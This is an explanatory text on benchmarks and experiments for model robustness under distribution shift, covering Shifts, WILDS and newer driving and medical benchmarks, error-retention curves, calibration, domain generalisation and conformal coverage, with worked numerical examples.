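Measuring how much a model's error grows between two actual hospitals requires labelled data from both, because a theorem can only bound the growth under an assumed shift. A benchmark is a public collection of such labelled data, with fixed rules for splitting the data and scoring models, so that many teams can test their models on the same shift.

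Russian technology company Yandex and several universities released the Shifts benchmark in 2021. It covers weather forecasting, translation and the movement of vehicles around a self-driving car. Shifts 2.0 added brain scans and cargo ships in 2022. The models released with both versions were research systems whose scores are now out of date, but the test designs and the ways the models failed are still useful to anyone writing a safety requirement.

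### Matched and shifted test sets

For each task, Malinin and colleagues divide the data into a training set, a development set for tuning and an evaluation set for the final score. The development and evaluation sets both contain in-domain and shifted data, but their shifted data come from different places or periods. A model tuned to perform well on the development cities is therefore still tested on new cities in the final evaluation.

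The model receives no information about which cases are shifted. The data include labels for place and weather, but Malinin and colleagues intend them only for later analysis. This setup imitates real driving, where conditions vary too widely to list in advance.

Earlier researchers usually measured robustness by how far accuracy fell on shifted data, and uncertainty by how well it separated shifted cases from in-domain ones. The uncertainty test can penalise a good model, because uncertainty should be low when a model predicts traffic correctly on an unfamiliar street and high when it fails on a rare scene from its own training city. Malinin and colleagues therefore score robustness and uncertainty together, by how large the errors are and whether uncertainty rises with them.

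### Uncertainty from disagreement

Most of the baseline models are ensembles, which combine several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where the training data determine the answer and to differ where they don't, so the spread of the predictions indicates knowledge uncertainty. Averaging the predictions also tends to reduce errors, because the networks learn different accidental patterns whose effects partly cancel out.

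If each network predicts both a value and a variance, the ensemble's uncertainty is

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted values.

In an ensemble of networks, the average of the predicted variances reflects data uncertainty, and the variance between the networks' predictions reflects knowledge uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict how far a car will travel in the next second, each with a variance of 4 m². On a familiar road they all predict 10 m, so the total variance is 4 m². In an unfamiliar city they predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 m, which adds a variance of 8 m² and raises the total to 12 m².

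Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input several times and measure how much the outputs differ. This avoids training several networks, but the outputs vary less because they all come from variations on one solution.

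Both methods can miss a mistake that all the networks share. If no training scene contains snow, five networks of the same design may misread a snow-covered lane in the same way, and their agreement will look like confidence.

### The error-retention curve

To score uncertainty, Malinin and colleagues simulate deferral. They sort the n test cases by the model's uncertainty, from lowest to highest, and call the errors e₁ to eₙ. They then replace the predictions for the k most uncertain cases with the correct answers, as if a perfect human had taken over. The mean error becomes

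E(k) = (e₁ + … + eₙ₋ₖ) / n.

The divisor remains n because deferred cases still count, with an error of zero. The *error-retention curve* plots this mean error against the share of cases that the model keeps. Better models have a smaller area under this curve, called the *R-AUC*.

For example, if five cases have errors of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 4, in order of rising uncertainty, the mean error is 1.0. Deferring the most uncertain case removes the error of 4 and cuts the mean across all five to 0.2. If the ranking were reversed, the deferred case would have an error of 0, and the mean would stay at 1.0.

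| Cases deferred | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | R-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Reversed ranking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Random ranking, on average | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |

A model can also lower its R-AUC by making smaller errors, even if its uncertainty estimates are worthless. A second model with a mean error of 0.3 and a random ranking would have an R-AUC of 0.15, which is better than the original model's 0.18. But if a hospital can send one case in five to a specialist, the original model has the lower mean error, 0.2 compared with 0.24. The R-AUC averages over every deferral rate from none to all, whereas a hospital or car operates at one rate. A safety requirement should therefore fix the rate and limit the error at that rate. Malinin and colleagues do something similar by also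 reporting scores for models that defer 5% of cases.

### Vehicle motion: from Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

Yandex's self-driving cars recorded the driving task's 600,000 ten-second scenes in six places. A model uses the first five seconds of a scene to predict where another vehicle will go in the next five. It can output up to five trajectories, with a confidence for each and one uncertainty score for the whole prediction. The standard training set contains 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow. The final test set combines 26,865 similar scenes with 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, some of them in rain or snow. Yandex oversampled scenes on which its own prediction system had made mistakes, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary driving.

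When a car could take several paths, average squared error can favor a model that predicts none of them over one that predicts them all. Suppose a car at a T-junction will end up 10 m to the left or 10 m to the right, with equal probability. A model that predicts both turns has an average squared error of about 200, because half of its probability is always on the wrong side. A model that predicts the car will drive straight ahead into the wall has an error of only about 100. Malinin and colleagues therefore introduced the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL), a score based on the probability that the model gave to the true path. Lower is better, and in this example cNLL is about 1 for the model that predicts both turns and about 50 for the one that predicts driving into the wall.

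One baseline combines five networks trained to imitate recorded trajectories. Each network generates ten trajectories, and all five networks score the plausibility of all 50. The ensemble keeps the five trajectories with the highest average scores, and low scores indicate high uncertainty. Its average distance from the true path, weighted by confidence, was 1.03 m on unshifted scenes and 1.30 m on shifted ones. Its cNLL rose from 57.8 to 95.0.

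The ensemble's uncertainty distinguished shifted scenes from Moscow ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 52.1%. But it was good at finding errors. Its R-AUC was 10.57, while a random ranking would give 32.6, half the mean cNLL of 65.2 over the whole test.

Malinin and colleagues suggest that high data uncertainty in every city may have masked the difference. The inputs may also hide it, because the models receive a map and the tracked positions and speeds of road users, not camera images. Snow can affect these inputs only by changing how people drive or how well the sensors track them. A car going straight in Tel Aviv may produce much the same inputs as one in Moscow.

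The weather task shows that detecting a shift and detecting errors can require different measures. Its models learned from warm and temperate climates and then forecast temperatures in snowy and polar ones. Disagreement between the networks distinguished the two groups of climates with an AUC of 78.3%, compared with 66.0% for total variance. Total variance was better at distinguishing acceptable forecasts from unacceptable ones, with 52.4% compared with 49.8% on a different metric, the area under a curve of F1 scores. A plausible reason is that changeable weather in a familiar climate causes large errors without any shift. Requirements that a system recognise unfamiliar conditions and that it defer when it is likely to be wrong may therefore need separate tests.

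### The 2021 challenge and later scores

Yandex Research ran a public competition on the three original tasks at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. According to the organisers' *Shifts Challenge* page, entrants received the final test inputs without the answers or the labels for place and weather. Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge* reports 50 participants in the development phase, of whom 17 teams and individuals continued to the final phase. Nobody beat the organisers' model at translation, so that track had no winner.

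The driving entries improved greatly on the baseline. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the runner-up, which represents lanes and vehicle paths as a graph instead of a picture. Pustynnikov and Eremeev trained it on half the data with a single graphics card. A separate part of the model estimates uncertainty in one pass by measuring how far a scene's internal features are from those of the training scenes.

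*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) uses two modules. One learns how densely the training scenes fill the model's internal feature space and flags scenes from sparse regions as new. The other learns to predict the size of the model's error. Together they added about 5% to the running time, whereas running five networks in sequence instead of one adds 400%.

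| Model | Mean error (cNLL) | R-AUC | R-AUC as a share of mean error | AUC for detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-network baseline, 2021 | 65.2 | 10.57 | 16% | 52.1% |
| Pustynnikov and Eremeev | 15.6 | 2.62 | 17% | 54.0% |
| Wiederer and colleagues | 12.0 | 2.21 | 18% | 59.3% |

The R-AUC and the mean error both fell to about a fifth of their original values, so the ratio between them hardly changed (a random ranking gives 50%). This ratio is a rough measure, because it also depends on how the errors are distributed, but it suggests that nearly all the progress came from better predictions rather than better ranking of them. Pustynnikov and Eremeev say their model can detect out-of-distribution examples, but an AUC of 54% barely supports this.

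In a second version of their model, Wiederer and colleagues measured error as distance. A random ranking would have had an R-AUC of 0.536 and a perfect one 0.190. The error-predicting module reached 0.232, 88% of the way from random to perfect. Its AUC for detecting the shift was only 52.3%, barely above chance, so a car with this module could identify unreliable predictions fairly well but fail to detect that it had left Moscow.

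### Brain scans from an unseen hospital

In the medical task of Shifts 2.0, a model labels every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, of a brain scan as either healthy tissue or a white-matter lesion caused by multiple sclerosis. The training set has only 33 scans, from the French cities of Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon and the Dutch town of Best. The shifted development set comes from Ljubljana, Slovenia, and the final test uses 74 scans from Lausanne, Switzerland. Patients in Lausanne can withdraw their data at any time, so the hospital keeps the scans and researchers submit their programs to run on them. This also prevents anyone from tuning a model to the test scans.

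The usual score for such a task is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of voxels that both the model and the experts marked, divided by the number the model marked plus the number the experts marked. It tends to be higher for patients with more lesion tissue. The shifted sites have more patients with small lesions, so a drop in the ordinary coefficient could be due to lesion size alone. Malinin and colleagues use a version that corrects for this.

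| Model | Score, in-domain | Score, Lausanne | R-AUC, in-domain | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single convolutional network | 67.6% | 55.8% | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| Ensemble of five | 68.9% | 57.5% | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| Single network trained with dropout | 63.9% | 54.4% | 2.66 | 9.71 |
| The same with Monte Carlo dropout | 61.8% | 50.1% | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| Single transformer network | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.95 | 6.47 |
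| Ensemble of five transformers | 71.4% | 59.5% | 0.63 | 2.88 |

The best ensemble lost 12 points at Lausanne. Using five transformers instead of one gained less than 3 points there, and using transformers instead of convolutional networks gained 2, both far less than the loss. The ensemble improved the uncertainty estimates far more, with an R-AUC less than half that of a single transformer. Monte Carlo dropout made the markings worse but still reduced the R-AUC, because its uncertainty estimates were more informative. A radiologist who checks the most uncertain regions might therefore prefer Monte Carlo dropout to the single network, but a hospital that uses the markings unchecked would not.

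It isn't clear how much of the 12-point drop the shift itself caused, because the new site's scans may simply be harder to mark. In a side experiment, Malinin and colleagues trained models on one site at a time. The model trained on scans from Ljubljana scored 57.0% there but 70.3% at Bordeaux, which was not in its training data. No one trained a model on Lausanne scans, so there is no local score to compare with the 59.5%. A hospital needs that comparison to know how much performance it would lose by using an outside model, because a model trained on its own scans might do no better.

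In the same experiment, one model's score depended heavily on the decision threshold, which is the probability above which a model marks a voxel as lesion. The model from Rennes scored 35.8% at Ljubljana with the threshold that had worked best at Rennes. When the researchers chose the threshold using labelled Ljubljana scans, the score rose to 47.4% without any retraining. The same step left the Bordeaux model's score at 34.7%. Rennes has eight training scans and Bordeaux five, so these figures are rough. Still, they give a hospital a reason to test whether a new threshold is enough before it pays for a new model.

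### Ships in conditions that nobody recorded

Shifted test data lack some of the same cases as the training data. Ships rarely travel fast in a storm, so a model can learn that bad weather goes with low speed. A test on other voyages won't expose the mistake, because captains slow down in storms on those too. Road data are likely to lack examples of fast driving in snow, since careful drivers slow down.

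The ship task in Shifts 2.0 supplements real data with a physics-based simulation. The real data are four years of minute-by-minute measurements from one cargo ship, and the models predict its engine power from speed, weather and other conditions. Malinin and colleagues built the simulation and used it to recalculate the power for the recorded voyages, then to create 2.5 million cases in which every condition varies independently, so that high speed is as common in storms as in calm weather. The table gives errors in kilowatts for two single models: a neural network that learns a range for each of its parameters instead of one value (variational inference), and a symbolic model from DeepSea, a company whose software plans ships' routes.

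| Model | Real, in-domain | Real, shifted | Simulated, in-domain | Simulated, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,255 | 1,916 | 1,072 | 1,458 |
| Symbolic model | 1,403 | 2,366 | 1,120 | 1,213 |

The neural network performed better on the real voyages, including the shifted ones, and on the simulated version of ordinary voyages. It performed worse when all combinations of conditions were equally common, because it relied on correlations that hold on ordinary voyages and fail elsewhere. The ranking changed again when deferral was taken into account. On the full range of combinations, an ensemble of ordinary neural networks had larger errors than an ensemble of symbolic models but a slightly better R-AUC (4.20 against 4.41, where lower is better), because its uncertainty was better at identifying the cases it got wrong.

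The reversal is imperfect evidence. The simulation assumes that only the recorded conditions matter, but real ships also slow down as marine growth builds up on the hull in ways that are hard to predict. DeepSea's formula may also resemble the simulator's equations, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Even so, testing only on recorded voyages would not have revealed the network's weakness. Driving researchers use simulators for a similar purpose.

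### Domain labels in WILDS

WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, differs from Shifts in what it reveals to the model. It has ten datasets, six of images, three of text and one of molecules, and supplies a *domain label* with each example, such as the hospital that a scan came from. With these labels a developer can train a model to do well at every hospital in the data instead of on average. A later extension added unlabelled examples for adapting models to a new domain. In Malinin and colleagues' account, WILDS was the most comprehensive benchmark for generalising to new domains in 2022, but its standard tests did not score uncertainty. They also object that many real systems have no domain label to work with. (They were promoting a rival benchmark.)

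The objection is stronger for driving than for medicine. A hospital knows where it made a scan and usually which scanner it used, so a test that omits this information may be harder than the real task. A car that drives into fog gets no label for it. Even in a hospital, labels identify only the changes that someone thought to record, and a software update that redefines a variable may not change any label.

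### Using a benchmark as evidence

Any fixed benchmark covers only particular shifts. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may "get 'lucky'" on their test data and still fail in use, so they put more trust in findings that recur across tasks. Performance dropped at shifted sites in all five of their tasks, but detecting shift from uncertainty worked fairly well for weather and hardly at all for driving. The sites are also not a random sample. Malinin and colleagues chose Ljubljana for development partly because models lost the most accuracy there, so its results are weak evidence about the average new hospital. In a safety case, a poor score at Lausanne is evidence of a weakness, but a good score would be evidence only about Lausanne and places that the developer can show to be similar.

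They also acknowledge that they never tested how anyone would use the uncertainty estimates. They don't know how best to show a doctor each voxel's uncertainty so that it helps rather than distracts, or how a route planner should use an uncertain estimate of engine power. Wiederer and colleagues also leave open how a car's planning software should use their two scores.

This matters because the error-retention curve counts every deferred case as having zero error. In the earlier example with five cases, suppose the human has an average error of 0.5 per case. Deferring one case now gives a mean error of (1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.3, and deferring all five gives 0.5. Deferring as many cases as possible is no longer the best policy, and R-AUC understates the real error. To set a deferral rate, a hospital also has to measure how often its own staff are wrong on the cases the model would send them.

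### Newer benchmarks

Newer driving benchmarks are designed to make results comparable across datasets and types of shift. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common platform for training and testing motion-prediction models on several datasets under the same conditions, and reports that the leading models were still vulnerable to distribution shift and to other road users who deliberately try to cause errors.

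*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) creates shifts without collecting new data. It ranks about 45,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset by some property and holds back the extreme ones for testing. One version holds back the 15% of scenes that are most safety-relevant for the car, and another holds back unusual road layouts. A third holds back the 15% with the most background road users, whom human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's decisions, and then deletes these road users from the test scenes. Averaged over five models, the distance between the predicted and true end points grew by 21%, compared with less than 1% under a random split, even though the deletion shouldn't affect a good prediction.

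Navarro and colleagues give each model two scores, both built from ratios of a reference error to the model's error. For *quality*, the reference is the error of a simple predictor that sees neither the map nor other road users. For *stability*, it is the model's own error under a random split. Both scores are necessary because a model can be stable because it has little accuracy to lose, as the simple predictor was in the test with deleted road users. Its stability was 0.954, higher than Wayformer's 0.917, but its predicted end points were off by 12.8 m, compared with 2.9 m for Wayformer.

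The stability score can also be high when a model's predictions have become less accurate. On the same test, a model called MTR scored 0.991, which suggests the shift did almost no harm, but its end-point error grew by 21%. The score averages five error measures, and one of them, the rate of predicted collisions, fell by 39%, presumably because there were fewer road users to collide with. Without that measure, MTR's stability would be about 0.93. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per test, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Neither of their scores involves deferral.

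Other researchers are still working on the detection problem from 2021. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) builds on the observation that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce different gradients from familiar ones. Gradients are the adjustments that training would make to a network's parameters in response to an example. Computing the usual gradient requires the true future path, which a moving car doesn't have. The method therefore has the network predict the second half of a vehicle's recorded past from the first half, so the car can check the prediction immediately.

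*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tests deferral on medical images distorted with artificial noise and blur, rather than on scans from another hospital. Under strong distortion, the Dice coefficient fell from 0.764 to 0.186. Uncertainty was still somewhat useful for finding wrong pixels, with its AUC falling from 0.765 to 0.655, but deferring the most uncertain pixels helped little because most of the pixels were wrong. The paper proposes flagging whole images for review, instead of deferring single pixels, when this AUC falls below about 0.70. To apply this rule, a hospital would first need experts to label some of its own images.

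## Experiments comparing methods for robustness and uncertainty

Wiederer and colleagues beat the 2021 driving baseline by changing the network, the training and the uncertainty estimate together, so their scores don't show how much each change contributed. Comparative experiments keep the data and networks as similar as possible and vary only the method.

Two of these experiments shaped later work. In 2019, researchers at Google and DeepMind found that models' predicted probabilities, even when accurate on in-domain data, became less accurate as the shift grew. In 2020, researchers at Facebook found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well on unfamiliar data as methods designed for it. Later experiments support the 2019 result, but researchers who propose new methods still dispute the 2020 one.

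### Calibration as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They measured calibration by the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which compares a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, with how often that answer is right. The calculation sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence, with n_b predictions in bin b:

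ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

For example, suppose a model reads 100 scans. On 60 of them its confidence is 95% and it gets 54 right, an accuracy of 90%. On the other 40 its confidence is 70% and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

A low ECE does not make a model useful. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) compared five pretrained models on retinal images and found that the one with the lowest ECE had the worst Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers.

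The usual repair for poor calibration is *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a raw score z_k for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's probabilities using a single number, the temperature T, which is 1 in an ordinary network. The developer picks the T that best fits the probabilities to held-out labelled data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Changing T doesn't change the most probable answer, so accuracy stays the same. When there are only two possible answers, it doesn't change the order of the cases by confidence either, so temperature scaling can't help a hospital choose which of these cases to defer.

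When a model chooses between two answers, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Suppose a model gives 98% confidence (odds of 49:1) to a group of in-domain scans but is right on only 87.5% of them (odds of 7:1). A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to the correct 87.5%. At a new hospital, the model's unscaled confidence is still 98%, but it is right on only 70% of scans, so the scaled confidence of 87.5% is 17.5 points too high. The correct temperature there would be about 4.6, and the developer needs labels from the new hospital to find it.

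Ovadia and colleagues saw this pattern in distorted photographs. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under mild distortion and a much higher one under strong distortion, where ensembles of ten networks did best. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. On advertising data with scrambled inputs, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. That can happen if a network is underconfident in-domain, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and makes the network's later wrong predictions more confident.

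Calibration under distribution shift remains a problem for large pretrained models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear satellite images and tested it on heavily clouded ones. For one pretrained model, the ECE under cloud was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Ensembles helped but left large errors. A Gaussian process as the final layer, which is designed to be less certain far from its training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

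### Domain generalisation methods

*Domain generalisation* methods train on labelled data from several places to find patterns that hold in all of them and may also hold somewhere new. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Other methods match the distributions of features across domains, which can make predictions worse when prevalence differs.

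*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) first compared ordinary training with the best published results on four image datasets. Ordinary training scored 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points higher, but it used a larger network than most earlier studies, along with random crops and colour changes, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore gave ordinary training and eight specialised methods the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts. They held out each domain in turn and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training was still as good as any of the other methods.

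Tuning is particularly difficult here because a developer has no labelled data from the new domain to use in choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that many papers did not report how they chose their settings, so some may have used the test data. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The problem has persisted. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) report in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It* that the public training program for EVA-X, a chest X-ray model, keeps whichever version scores highest on the test set.

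None of the seven datasets in the 2020 study came from medicine or driving. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that invariant risk minimisation clearly beat ordinary training on photographs of diseased eyes. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that its method, which trains on the features of an unchanged pretrained model, beat the usual approach of training that model further. Both papers propose a new method, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains that such papers reported before 2020 to inconsistent evaluation. A hospital therefore has good reason to ask a vendor to compare its method with ordinary training, using the same network, data and tuning effort for both.

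### Ensembles and pretrained models on medical images

A pretrained or *foundation* model has learned general visual features from a very large collection of images, often without labels. A developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller labelled set for the task. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared such models with networks trained from scratch, training 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical.

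| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | 169,758 images from one scanner model | 152,996 images from five other scanner models and a second image type |
| Disease or no finding in chest X-rays | 129,732 images from one collection | 25,000 images from another |
| Diabetic eye disease | 35,126 images from the United States | 5,406 images from France and India |
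| Tumours in tissue samples | 272,192 image patches from three hospitals | 119,958 patches from two other hospitals |

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on shifted data than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. After a further test, the researchers attributed this advantage to pretraining rather than to the models' larger size. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their individual members, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated.

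For single models, the most reliable correction was to add photographs of textures, such as fabric, to the data for fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added a set about a tenth of that data's size and labelled each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class. This probably works by raising the temperature, which makes the model less confident about everything. That helps on shifted data, where models tend to be overconfident, but often worsens calibration on in-domain data. With ensembles, adding textures often did harm, perhaps because averaging several networks already lowers their confidence. The best approach for an ensemble was to scale each network separately before averaging, without the textures.

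Seelaboyina and Khan found that fine-tuning settings can change which model performs better. On 25,596 chest X-rays, EVA-X-S, a small model pretrained on about 520,000 X-rays, reached an AUC of 0.828. An ensemble of five networks pretrained on everyday photographs reached 0.814 and took almost eight times as long to run. But EVA-X-S reached only 0.798 when fine-tuned with the ensemble's settings. These were in-domain tests, and some pretraining images came from the same X-ray collection, so EVA-X-S's advantage may be smaller at a new hospital.

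Their ensemble was also badly calibrated, with an ECE of 39.7 points. Its members had all trained with extra weight on rare diseases, which pushed their probabilities in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error that every member shares. Recalibrating each network before averaging reduced the ECE to 1.3 points.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

*Out-of-distribution detection* aims to identify individual inputs that are unlike the training data. A detector might use low confidence, disagreement between networks, or the distance between the features a network computes for an input and those it computes for the training examples.

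Some unfamiliar inputs fit none of the model's categories, so any prediction is wrong, and detecting that the input is unfamiliar also detects an error. Ovadia and colleagues gave letters to networks that could only recognise digits, and most of the methods they tested still produced confident predictions. The equivalent in driving would be an object that the detector has no category for.

A model may well read a scan from a new scanner correctly, so detecting unfamiliar scans is different from detecting errors. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 scans, 200 of them on a new machine. The model is wrong on 4% of the old machine's scans (32 errors) and 8% of the new machine's (16 errors). A perfect detector of unfamiliar scans would send all 200 new scans to a radiologist, who would review 184 correct predictions to catch 16 of the 48 errors. A perfect error detector could catch all 48 by flagging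 only 48 scans.

The doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) treats out-of-distribution inputs and errors on familiar inputs as two problems that a car must handle together. To find errors, Corbière trains a second network to predict the probability that the main network gives to the correct answer. This probability is informative because a network that is 90% confident in a wrong answer gives the correct one at most 10%. To handle both problems together, the thesis develops a separate measure that responds to confusion between classes and to a lack of knowledge.

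*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined several prediction tasks with Covid-19 data. Two standard tests that compare whole datasets detected a shift in every task, but they could not distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it still worked.

### Conformal coverage on real shifted data

Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) measured coverage when this condition fails. They trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics and used 1,000 images for calibration. Coverage met its target on new images from the same clinics but fell short on images from two other clinics. It also fell short when they changed only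 the proportion of tumour images.

Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the coverage. This may be harder in practice, because a hospital has to calibrate on current patients and apply the result to future ones. In the experiment, each slide yields thousands of small images, so 1,000 images chosen at random can come from the same slides and patients as the test images.

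In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of death in intensive care on 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. They calibrated for 90% coverage at some hospitals and tested at others. They then split the test patients by whether their records contained a certain measurement. In the group whose coverage was further from 90%, the gap averaged 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Calibrating the two groups separately reduced it to between 1.7 and 2.6 points.

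These figures combine patients from all the test hospitals, which can hide failures. If coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%. When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the benefit of their method shrank for all three models and turned into a small loss for one. A coverage requirement should therefore apply to each hospital.

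Coverage can fall far below its target when populations differ more. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) calibrated kidney disease models on one public dataset and applied them to hospital patients from another. Coverage fell from 97% to 22%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave only one possible answer for almost every patient, so a doctor would have seen confident predictions that were wrong about three times in four.

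A shift can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicted vehicles' paths and calibrated its prediction regions on traffic slower than 5 metres per second. The regions covered 89.7% of slow vehicles and 99.8% of faster ones, whose paths are straighter. The paper concludes that coverage never falls under a speed shift, but it tested only the change from slow to fast. Regions calibrated on fast traffic would presumably be too small for slow vehicles, which turn more often.

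Recalibrating on local data can restore coverage without improving the model. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on one driving dataset and applied it to another, CODA. After they recalibrated on CODA, the enlarged boxes fully contained 72% of objects, above the guaranteed minimum of 60%. But on CODA the larger boxes helped with fewer of the objects that the detector had located badly. Scaling each box's margin by the detector's estimate of its error made the boxes fit better but lowered coverage by about two percentage points.

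### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new site are slow and expensive to collect, so developers would like to estimate accuracy before they have any. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures* cites a 2021 finding that image classifiers with higher in-domain accuracy also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. The brain-scan models in Shifts 2.0 follow this pattern. A straight line fitted to the in-domain and Lausanne scores of five of the six models predicts a Lausanne score of 59.2% for the sixth, the ensemble of transformers, which actually scored 59.5%. The prediction is very close, although six closely related models are a small sample.

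The pattern describes only how the models rank, and all six still lost about 10 to 13 points at Lausanne. Fitting the line also required labels from Lausanne. The line can instead be estimated without labels from agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, if agreement and accuracy follow the same line. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of in-domain cases and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 65%. A one-point difference in-domain then corresponds to a 1.5-point difference on new data, so a model with 86% accuracy in-domain should have about 74% at the new site.

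A model's average confidence is another estimate of its accuracy. The two are equal if the model is calibrated, but after a shift they can differ by as much as the ECE. Garg and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, though they also proved that no such estimate works under every shift. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of in-domain cases above it equals the model's in-domain accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of in-domain cases, and 90% of all in-domain cases have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 78% of cases at a new hospital exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.

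All of these estimates fail when the networks make the same mistake, because confidence and agreement then stay high while accuracy falls. The ranking of the models can also reverse if one relies on a shortcut, as happened in the ship simulation.

Good in-domain coverage does not predict good coverage elsewhere. In the Covid-19 study, coverage on validation data was between 84% and 100% for every task but later ranged from 12% to 100%. Estimates made without labels can help a hospital decide where to collect labels first, but a safety case that relies on them also needs evidence that they work for the kind of shift involved.

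### Error costs, computing time and the people who receive deferred cases

Accuracy, ECE and average coverage do not distinguish a missed pedestrian from a false alarm. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports both kinds of error for a camera-based detector. With a threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects on average, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. New thresholds for night-time conditions brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car that braked for every false alarm could hardly move, yet the detector would have met a requirement that limited only misses.

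Taylor and colleagues propose letting the developer choose how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided, which restates the earlier cost formula. They plan to add a guaranteed limit on misses in each kind of weather.

Computing time may rule out the methods that do best in these comparisons. Ries and colleagues judge that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need too much computation for real-time object detection, so they use a single network that also predicts its own error. In Seelaboyina and Khan's test, five networks took 1.81 milliseconds per X-ray and EVA-X-S took 0.23, a difference that a hospital would not notice. But Seelaboyina and Khan processed 64 images at a time on a powerful data-centre chip and did not count the time needed to prepare the images, so their results are a poor guide to speed in a car, which has to handle each frame as it arrives. A fair comparison for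 driving would give every method the same time limit on the vehicle's own computer.

None of these experiments measured how a doctor or remote operator handled the cases a model referred to them. Mehrtens and colleagues show why this matters with a model that has two possible diagnoses and 90% coverage. For 100 patients, it could give only the correct diagnosis for 80, both diagnoses for 10 and only the wrong one for 10, or it could give both diagnoses for 90 and only the wrong one for 10. Coverage is the same, but in the second case the doctor has to diagnose 90 patients without help from the model.

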